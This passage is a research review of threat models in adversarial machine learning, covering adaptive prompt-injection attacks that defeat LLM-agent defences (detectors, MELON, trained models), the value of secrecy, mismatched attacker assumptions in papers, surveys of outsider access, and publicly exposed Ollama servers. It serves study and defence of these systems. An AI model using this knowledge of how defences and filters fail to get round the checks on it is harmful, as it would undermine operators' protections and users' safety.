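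These results make attackers look stronger than they would usually be in practice. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, which somebody sending a malicious email would rarely have, and both agents ran on small open models. The adapted attacks on the second agent also did far better than ordinary attacks had done on it with no defence. The optimisation had evidently made the attacks stronger in general, so not all of the increase was due to the defences failing.

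Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a broader test of twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used large computing budgets and gave attackers access ranging from the model's parameters to only its text output. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Three detectors failed more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. These figures can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks differed.

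They also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together beat every defence they attacked. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it shows that a defence can survive an automated test and still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues think that evaluation of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than evaluation of image defences had been ten years earlier, because designers were again testing against fixed lists of old attacks. The papers that followed in 2026 mostly confirm the gap, though not always its size:

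- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on a set of defences. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.
- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models without focusing on separate defences. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget.
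- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations meant to stop a model from leaking secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

The filter's success is encouraging, but a program can check a response for a known secret much more easily than it can check whether an essay is harmful. For agents, the equivalent is a program outside the model that checks each action against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for such programs in which the attacker knows the policy.

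The word "adaptive" is also now used more loosely in this work. Carlini and Wagner's informed attacker had the detector's parameters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker can't see the defence's internals but can attack the defended agent for up to ten rounds, revising the attack after each response. Because this attacker adapts by trial and error, keeping the design secret would probably slow the attack without preventing it.

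### What could the key be?

Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret, and several parts of a machine learning system could serve as that key. Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might hide: the architecture, the parameters, the training algorithm, the training data, the random choices made when the model runs, and access to the model itself. They believe a convincing threat model should let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. The defender could then still keep the parameters, the training data and the randomness secret.

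None of these works quite like a cryptographic key, because in machine learning a roughly correct guess is often good enough. A good cipher may have 2^128 possible keys, and a key with one wrong digit is as useless as a random guess.

The model's parameters are the most obvious thing to keep secret. But as the tests on Gmail's file classifier showed, an attacker can largely make up for not having them by training many surrogate models. A defender who suspects a leak also has to retrain the model, which is much slower than changing a password.

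Keeping the training data secret protects a defence even less. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector based on familiarity, they gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a substitute detector from that 5%, and the attack worked as well as before without larger changes to the images.

Randomness meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because the defender can make a new random choice for every query and stores nothing for the attacker to extract. But it didn't protect the defence in the table above that resizes and pads images. That defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and then places it at random in a 331-pixel frame. An image of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 2² + 3² + … + 33² = 12,528 possible patterns. Its designers tested attacks that covered some of these patterns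 and thought that covering many more would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues looked for one change to the image that worked on average over all patterns. They counted it as a success only if it fooled the model in ten tries out of ten, and they succeeded on every image.

Random choices must therefore make the attack harder, not just be unpredictable. They did so for the detector that randomly switched off parts of the network, where the attacker had to change colour photos about five times as much.

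Several researchers have proposed defences that rely on a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, published their algorithm but kept a key secret, and claimed protection only against attackers without the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classification, and the defender can replace the key by retraining the model. *The Taboo Trap* suggests that a vendor could sell a mass-market version and an industrial version with different keys, so that attacks developed on the first would fail on the second.

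That last claim provides a good test for any proposed key, which is to measure how well an attack prepared under one key works under another. Google's scrambled classifier does fairly well on this test, because attacks prepared on surrogates with other keys mostly failed.

### How much is secrecy worth?

Some researchers think Kerckhoffs's principle concedes too much to the attacker. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) points out that a defender whose system has to withstand unlimited probing is at a disadvantage from the start, and treats security as a game in which each side can try to hide information from the other. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) accepts that hiding the design makes attacks harder, but considers the gain small because adaptive attackers get around it.

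Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence, MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden request and flags the input if the agent takes the same action both times. An attack that didn't take the defence into account succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is useful but far from enough to make the system secure.

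Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer the most careful case for secrecy. They studied transfer attacks in which the attacker gets only one attempt. The defender can deploy an ordinary model or a defended one, and the attacker can likewise use an ordinary or a defended surrogate. In tests of nine attacks on 181 models, the attacker usually did better when the two matched. This is the share of ImageNet pictures that the target got wrong under one of the attacks:

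| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces that it uses a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. Now suppose the defender secretly picks an ordinary model with probability q. It should choose q so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

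58.2q + 30.0(1 − q) = 34.8q + 36.4(1 − q)

The solution is q ≈ 0.215, which gives an error rate of 36.1% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. By this measure, the defender loses about 0.3 percentage points through openness. Fenaux and colleagues found some loss in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, ranging from 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

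They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, which is true in their game. But their transparent defender must commit to one type of model, so, as they note, openness can never help. A defender could instead publish the policy ("we deploy an ordinary model 21.5% of the time") and hide only which model is running. The attacker would gain nothing from knowing the policy, because both surrogates produce the same error rate. This is what Kerckhoffs recommended, with the policy as the public design and the choice of model as the key. The small disadvantage that Fenaux and colleagues measured comes from revealing the key.

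The table also shows that secrecy helps more when the attacker wrongly assumes that the target is undefended. Such an attacker causes errors on 30.0% of pictures instead of 36.4%, and the same attack on CIFAR-10 causes errors on 15.7% instead of 29.5%. According to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier studies of transfer attacks used only ordinary surrogates, so this mistake may be common. But the benefit disappears once attackers work out that a sensible defender would probably use a defended model. It might also disappear if they could send a few test queries, which the game doesn't allow.

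*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting many people to examine it. The two results are compatible, because Fenaux and colleagues' game leaves out the people who examine a defence to improve it. The history of image defences suggests that these people matter. Tramèr and colleagues could study the source code of all thirteen defences, and the designers of all but one acknowledged that the new attacks worked. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner couldn't get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even when they asked, and had to rebuild those defences before testing them.

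*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* distinguishes between secrecy as the main protection and secrecy as one measure among many. An operator has good reason to keep the details of a spam filter private, and can reasonably hope that this will slow some spammers. But claims about a defence's security should rest on tests in which the attacker knows the design. For MELON, attackers who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't.

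## Did papers evaluate the attackers they described?

Many of the defences that later attacks broke came from papers that promised protection against a strong attacker and then tested a weaker one. This is one of three separate ways in which a paper can fail to support its security claim:

- The paper states no threat model, so readers have to work out the attacker from the experiment.
- The paper states a threat model, but the experiment tests a different attacker.
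- The threat model and the experiment agree, but neither matches the scenario that the paper gives as its motive.

Researchers can fix a missing threat model by adding a paragraph, and they can replace an experiment that doesn't test the attacker described. If the scenario doesn't fit real attackers, they usually need a different research question.

### No stated attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Many of these papers never clearly stated what the attacker could do, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred it from the experiments. They found nearly the same rules in more than fifty papers and called them the "standard rules". Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may change it by no more than a fixed mathematical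 distance, and wins if the model then makes a mistake.

Papers on detecting altered images often didn't say whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that several proposed detectors could work if the attacker moves first, because the defender could then train on images made with the attacker's method. Carlini and Wagner let the attacker move second. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented the cycle of claims and refutations that followed. They are probably only partly right, because most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested performed much worse than claimed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use.

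Papers that use machine learning for security also often leave out the attacker. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. These papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware or finding flaws in code, and most are not about attacks on machine learning. The reviewers looked for ten pitfalls, including an "inappropriate threat model", meaning that the paper ignores attacks on the learning system itself.

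More than half of the 30 papers had this problem at least in part. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the two most common were unrepresentative data (90% of papers) and training with information that would not be available in practice (73%). The papers discussed the pitfalls they had in only 22% of cases. Two people reviewed each paper independently and agreed closely before they discussed it. But Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, and "at least in part" includes papers that had dealt with some of the problem. When they asked the papers' authors about the findings, the 49 who replied agreed with 63% of them on average.

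One experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how an attacker could use a flaw that such papers overlook. They trained a malware detector on harmless Android apps from Google's app store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the malware, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com.

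They present this as a flaw in data collection, but a malware author could exploit it too. Like the toy spam filter, the detector adds up weights, so including the address in a malicious app would make the app look more harmless. This is the good word attack again, and testing against even a simple attacker might have exposed the problem.

### A different attacker in the experiment

Hotoğlu and colleagues' spam study is a typical mismatched experiment, because it described an outsider but then used the filter's own scores. Apruzzese and colleagues found others among the 1,549 papers that the same four conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They picked 131 candidates by reading titles, abstracts and the sessions on machine learning. They kept the 88 that attacked or defended machine-learning systems, leaving out work on federated learning and secure computation. Two of the researchers independently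 answered twelve questions about each paper.

One of the 88 papers, by Zhao and others, set out to attack "real world object detectors" but defined the attacker's knowledge only in terms of a single model. A working product also prepares the input for the model and may apply further rules to its output, so an attacker who knows only the model knows only part of the system. Nearly 80% of the 88 papers likewise tested a single model by itself, and this share hardly changed over the three years.

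Xiao and others described a "black-box" attack on an unknown model, but that model was trained on the same dataset as the one in their white-box test. As the transfer experiments showed, the match between surrogate and target can determine whether an attack works. An outsider attacking a company's private model would rarely have such a close match.

A paper's own results can show that its attack was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. One sign is what Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", where a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. They found it in published work, including a paper by Song and others that reported higher accuracy against attackers who would accept any wrong answer than against those who needed a particular one.

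Readers often can't tell whether an experiment fits the threat model because the threat model is vague. Shan and others gave their attacker "direct access" to the model without saying whether the attacker could change it or only read it. Suya and others wrote in one sentence that the attacker had no access to the model and had access to it through an API, presumably meaning that the attacker could send queries but couldn't see the parameters. Most papers whose attackers used queries described the model's output only as "a probability", which leaves unclear whether the attacker saw one score or every score, although seeing every score is much more useful.

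Apruzzese and colleagues tried to identify four things about the weakest attacker in each paper: whether it knew the model's parameters, whether it knew what type of data the model handled, what output it saw, and what it knew or could change in the training data. They report "a remarkable lack of clarity" and decline to draw trends from the combined answers because every paper describes a different situation.

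In roughly two thirds of the 88 papers, even the weakest attacker saw more than the model's final label. That is a generous assumption for an outsider, but some of these papers test defences, where it makes the test stricter.

They recommend that papers stop using "white-box" and "black-box" and instead state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system, and whether the attacker can read or write to that component.

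### A threat model that fits no attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are allowed to submit, and give examples of systems for each class:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that no person could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
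| Non-suspicious input | Any input that a person would take for a real one | A group of banned people who need to get one member past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the necessary content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small, as the streaming example shows. Viewers want to watch the match for free, so they tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates have already used such obvious alterations.

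The standard rules come closest to the top row of the table, the only row for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example. Even that match is poor, because mathematical distance is a bad measure of what people notice. For example, moving a photo sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes many of its pixel values.

They then examined the scenarios that papers used to justify the standard rules. The most common was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Somebody who wants to cause a crash doesn't need to be subtle, and could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. In a well-known demonstration by Evtimov and others, the alterations to the signs were plainly visible,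 so the experiment didn't really follow the standard rules.

The other scenarios have similar problems:

- Malware authors, who only need a program that still works, would not start from a randomly chosen one and limit the number of features they change.
- An intruder who has to pass as a particular employee may also have to fool a guard. A good disguise works on both the guard and the camera, but specially patterned glasses might fool only the camera.
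- Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras would do better to obscure the number plate. If the software merely misreads it, the wrong person gets a ticket and contests it, and a human then looks at the photo.
- A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, but the bank can reverse the payment once an employee compares the cheque with the transaction. A traditional forgery might last longer.

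Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits to show what the standard rules leave out. Nobody had yet broken it when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer's team let the attacker change the background by any amount, but not the digit or the pixels near it. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. The defence's designers had not claimed it would stop such attacks, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could use them.

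The standard rules can even favour a less secure model. An attacker who can submit any ordinary image may not need to alter one, because the model already misclassifies some. If a model is 95% accurate, ten random images have a 40% chance of producing at least one error. If a defence against small changes lowers its accuracy to 90%, the chance rises to 65%. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

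Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Designers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. In an example taken from Goodfellow's work with Kannan and Kurakin, the paper shows that a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

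The search for scenarios was informal, and Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches. The top row may not be empty, because someone who alters stock photos so that a filter later blocks the people who post them would want the changes to go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that Gilmer's group also concentrated on image recognition and on papers published before 2018.

The 88 papers from 2019 to 2021 had moved only partly towards real applications. About 63% used image data. Apruzzese and colleagues say 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, but their own table lists five papers on malware and two on phishing, which is already 8%. Seventy-eight of the papers considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks. Security products often use older methods such as decision trees, which have no gradient for an attacker to follow, so some of the papers' attacks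 and defences may not work on them.

The papers were also weak on cost. About 57% measured some kind of cost, usually queries or lost performance, and 27% didn't mention it. Apruzzese and colleagues highlight just three that priced an attack in money. In one, Lovisotto and others fooled object detectors with light from a projector, and some suitable projectors sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two priced the queries needed to copy a model through a commercial service at a few dollars. The papers often left out the attacker's time and expertise, which may be the largest expense.

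### Attackers who help each other

Threat models usually describe one attacker working alone. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers with different goals who cooperate. Suppose one attacker wants an image that fools a model and another wants to train a copy of the same model. The first sends the model many queries and usually discards the answers once an image works. The second needs such answers to train the copy, so they could share the cost of the queries, or the first could sell the answers to the second.

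Duddu and colleagues describe each attacker by its objectives, knowledge and capabilities, and study two forms of cooperation:

- Someone who poisons the training data can help someone who attacks the finished model. For example, the poisoning can make the model behave more differently on data it has trained on, which makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set.
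- Someone who attacks the finished model can pass on what they learn. This might be better data for training a surrogate, information about the original training data, a model that behaves like the target, or knowledge of the target's architecture.

They predict which attacks will combine well by comparing what one attack produces with what another requires. They used this method to pick five combinations that nobody had studied, and confirmed the predictions in experiments.

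A paper might correctly describe an attacker who has no relevant data, test exactly that attacker, and still underestimate the danger if other people sell the attacker the missing data. The evidence so far shows that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is common. The real cases that Duddu and colleagues cite come from other fields, such as cryptocurrency price manipulation and markets for stolen personal data.

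### Why papers kept testing the same attacker

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the standard rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. If the allowed change is small enough, any altered image should keep the label of the original, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without a person checking the images. Testing whether an altered image still shows a recognisable person, or whether an altered malicious program still does its damage, takes much more work.

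Fixed rules also let researchers compare results, which encouraged more papers of the same kind. But the best defenses trained models against the permitted changes and didn't seem to protect against other changes. The score was also hard to calculate, since finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard in general. Later attacks repeatedly showed that reported scores were too high.

Researchers also have little access to the systems that real attackers face. Only about a fifth of the 88 papers experimented on models in real use, and none attacked an "invisible" system, meaning one whose ordinary users may not know when or why it makes a decision. Apruzzese and colleagues, who use that term, suspect that companies rarely permit such research, and note that confidentiality agreements usually cover these systems.

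Testing an attack on a public service can show that it works without showing why. Pajola and others made Google Translate produce wrong translations by altering characters, but from outside they couldn't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepares the text.

Peer review may also push researchers to assume an all-knowing attacker, whether or not one suits the application, if reviewers reject defence papers merely because the attacker lacks perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that such rejections are unfair.

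### Where practice improved

Apruzzese and colleagues found progress between 2019 and 2021. The share of papers that released their code rose from about 25% to 65%, and the share that used images fell from over 75% to about 50%. Fewer than 30% measured costs in 2019, compared with more than 60% in the following two years. The 2019 figures come from only 23 papers, so a few papers could shift them noticeably.

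Some papers also matched the attacker to the system more carefully. Barradas and others built a network-traffic classifier called FlowLens. They started with attackers who didn't know it existed, then gave them more knowledge and power. Nasr and others attacked a system that monitors live network traffic, and required their attacker to alter packets without knowing which ones would come next, as a real attacker would have to.

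Checklists make it harder to accidentally leave out the attacker. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide includes one, with items on stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, trying adaptive attacks and releasing code. The guide also recommends simple checks, such as whether attacks succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows. Arp and colleagues recommend a precise threat model that covers every stage of learning, and an attacker who adapts to the system and, where possible, has full knowledge of it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also recommends considering whole systems and the threats those systems are likely to face.

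This advice still circulates. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, republished the pitfalls study as *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading the ten pitfalls before designing an experiment. But evaluations of language-model defences in 2025 still fell short of good practice.

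Standard attack suites such as AutoAttack helped strengthen weak experiments, because designers no longer had to test their defences only with attacks they had written themselves. A suite doesn't replace attacks tailored to each defence, and it doesn't correct an unsuitable scenario.

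## How much access do deployed systems give outsiders?

Few of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on a system in real use, so most researchers have to guess what an outsider could reach. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build such systems. The survey ran from 21 April to 6 July 2023, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

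### Turning attacks into questions

The survey covers six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing (copying a model by collecting its answers), membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and attribute inference (deducing properties of the training data from the model's parameters). Each attack needs some combination of the training data, the ability to submit inputs, the parameters and the outputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked respondents to pick one project and say whether a third party could access each of these four.

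They recruited through social media, online communities for machine-learning engineers and personal contacts, and left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT. About three quarters of the respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. A third of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and 28% had more than 1,000.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of respondents |
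| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data, and submitting inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Parameters, and submitting inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Querying the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Querying the model | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Querying the model | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

The training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and the parameters in 75.5%. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. In 25.1% of cases, outsiders had no access. In 7.4%, they could submit inputs but not see outputs, which left them roughly in the position of a spammer who can't tell which messages arrive.

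Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. The poisoning figure may also overstate how often outsiders could carry out the attack. Respondents said whether outsiders could "access" the training data, which includes reading it, but a poisoning attacker has to change it. Usually only the maintainers of a published dataset can edit it, even though anyone can read it.

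### Query limits

Respondents also said how many queries a third party could make in total while the model was available. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that attacks needed in two earlier surveys of the literature. Another 19.1% of respondents gave no answer.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
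| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Most systems that allowed queries allowed either very few or an unlimited number, while the attacks in eight of the eleven evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so comparing the columns row by row exaggerates the mismatch. Adding up the rows better shows what researchers would gain from attacks that need fewer queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries fits about 24% of the systems, one that needs 100 fits 29%, and one that needs ten fits 44%. Going from 100 queries to ten therefore adds about three times as many systems as going from 1,000 to 100.

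The "none" row probably includes some systems that do allow queries, because the lowest answer on the published questionnaire was "fewer than 10", not zero. Even a few queries matter, since a transfer attack prepared on a surrogate needs only one attempt. Grosse and colleagues also report elsewhere in the paper that 48.1% of models could not be queried, which doesn't match the 36.5% in the table.

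The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the size of the input. More than half of the respondents had models with 10 to 1,000 features. At two queries per feature, a full finite-difference estimate of the gradient takes 200 queries for a model with 100 features, compared with more than half a million for a large colour photo. An ordinary business model may therefore take far fewer queries to attack than the image models in published attacks. However, this method needs numerical scores, and Grosse and colleagues didn't ask whether the models returned them. They dropped a planned question about such details because pretesting showed that it was too specific for a sample with so many kinds of system.

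### Public data in closed training sets

In a survey by Cinà and others, 13 of 16 poisoning papers studied attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three studied attacks that altered more. To estimate how much an outsider could alter in practice, Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the training data came from public sources. Of all respondents, 30.3% said none and 20.4% said less than 10%. At most 10.7% reported a share between 10% and 30%, the range most of the papers studied, and at most 30.3% reported a larger share. The last two figures are estimates because the answer options jumped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%".

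The share of public data is only an upper limit on what one attacker can change. A company might take all its images from the web, but an attacker who spends $1,000 on expired domain names controls only a small fraction of 1% of those images. The assumption that an attacker alters 10% to 30% of the data is therefore even less realistic than the survey suggests.

Public data also makes it less reassuring that 71.6% of respondents had closed training data. Of these, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their training data from public sources, and one in ten took over 75%. Those who took 1% or more make up about 30% of all respondents, compared with the 6.6% who let outsiders reach the training data directly. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

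An attacker can also tamper with a model that the company downloads, which requires no access to the company's data. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by third parties, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Of 32 backdoor papers in the survey by Cinà and others, 12 studied this situation.

### Reasons to doubt the percentages

Some features of the survey make systems look more closed than they are. A quarter of the respondents left at least one of the four access questions blank but still count in the percentages. Without them, the share that gave outsiders only inputs and outputs rises from 32.8% to 44%, and the share that gave no access rises from 25.1% to 34%. Only 51.7% of respondents had a model in production. Another 36% were still evaluating uses or developing a model, so they had no released model for outsiders to query.

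The results also count only access by third parties. Respondents could answer that a component was "under access control", which covers staff and clients. But a fraudster can open a bank account and get whatever access the bank gives its customers.

Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and their respondents were volunteers. They acknowledge that respondents could report only the access routes they knew about. Someone who had accidentally left a server open to the internet would presumably report it as closed.

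More recent studies have looked for such servers among the language models that people run on their own machines, which were mostly deployed after the survey. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices and counted 320,102 public services on 20 April 2025. Nearly half of them ran Ollama, a program for hosting language models. The total also includes general programming tools such as Jupyter Notebook, and some of the services refuse requests from strangers.

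In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and counted only addresses that gave a valid Ollama response. Their daily count peaked at 16,821 on 25 April 2025, five days after Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 Ollama services. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the search engine Hou and colleagues used also listed addresses that had since gone offline. Over the year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day and 10.3% on at least 90 days. On the last day, 16,059 were active.

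Ollama has no built-in password protection. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the official version for Docker, a common way of packaging software, accepts them from anywhere unless a firewall blocks them. Strangers can then send queries, and may also be able to copy or delete the model or install another one. They can also see which models the server holds, and since many people run openly published models, they can often download the same weights. All but a few of the survey's respondents said they gave far less access than this. The scans can't show what share of systems are exposed, because nobody knows how many are private.

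### What organisations worry about

The attacks that organisations worry about most don't closely match the access that outsiders have. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a machine-learning developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six model stealing, four a backdoored model, and only two evasion. None chose a supply-chain attack. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose one attack.)

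Three years later, Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders could attempt black-box evasion on about a third of systems but could reach the training data of only 6.6%. Both results can be right, because Kumar and colleagues asked about harm, not likelihood. They suspect that poisoning was memorable because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. The lack of concern about the supply chain is harder to defend, since many companies build on other people's models. Many of the security analysts assumed that large companies had already tested popular machine-learning libraries against attack.

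Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. The sample leaned towards security-conscious fields and left out start-ups, so the share of all organisations lacking these tools in 2020 was probably higher.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and 15 students. Of the eight professionals who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described how someone would attack one, and two chose evasion. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. These results come from six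 statistical tests on 12 people, and only the link between concern and a background in privacy would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple testing.

The students tried two hacking exercises. In one, they played a bakery employee who had taken a bribe from a rival bakery, and they had to poison the training data of their employer's chatbot so that it would misclassify the bakery's best-selling cookie. The employee had built the whole system and had its training data. The exercise shows students an attacker with access that few of the 2023 respondents gave outsiders, although an insider could well have it.

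Grosse and colleagues found no correlation between respondents' knowledge of security and how much access their systems gave. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry might matter more. A company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, while one that uses predictions internally doesn't. These decisions may protect systems even when they weren't made for security reasons. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a 2021 talk about a test of Microsoft's own defences, Anderson describes ordinary access control and permissions as the most important safeguard for machine-learning systems.

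### Intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector sends its alerts to the network's operators, so whoever sent the traffic doesn't see them. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that outsiders can therefore seldom query these systems, which rules out the query attacks that work on public image classifiers. An intruder who had taken over the detector could read its answers but would have little need to evade it.

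The attacker also has trouble controlling the input. The model receives features calculated from packets, such as the length of the longest packet or the time between packets, instead of the raw packets, and outsiders rarely know which features it uses. Some features depend on the replies of the machine under attack. Others are linked, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps in it. Many papers avoid these difficulties by assuming the attacker can edit the features directly.

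elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed papers published since 2022 and found three approaches that might work for an outsider, each with a drawback:

- Adding random bytes to packets needs no knowledge of the detector, but the attacker gets no feedback, and the padding can make the traffic easier to detect.
- Watching response times, processor use or dropped packets can reveal something about the detector's decisions, but these signals also change with network load, and collecting them takes long enough for someone to notice.
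- Training a surrogate on traffic from infected machines avoids queries, but the study that tried it gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

In one experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of three detectors prepared changes to the features that greatly reduced the detectors' accuracy on the same day. After one day's retraining on ordinary data, all three were again more than 90% accurate against the same attack. This suggests that stolen knowledge goes out of date quickly, but the test covered only three days of one 2018 dataset, and the attacker never updated the attack.

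The same researchers still use the all-knowing attacker to test defences. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) compared about 2,200 detector configurations and found that shallow networks with fewer features resisted attacks best. They call access to the model's gradients highly unrealistic for these systems, and chose this attacker as a deliberately harsh test. The attacker also edits the features directly, so the success rates don't show how many real intrusions would get through.

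## What have real attackers done?

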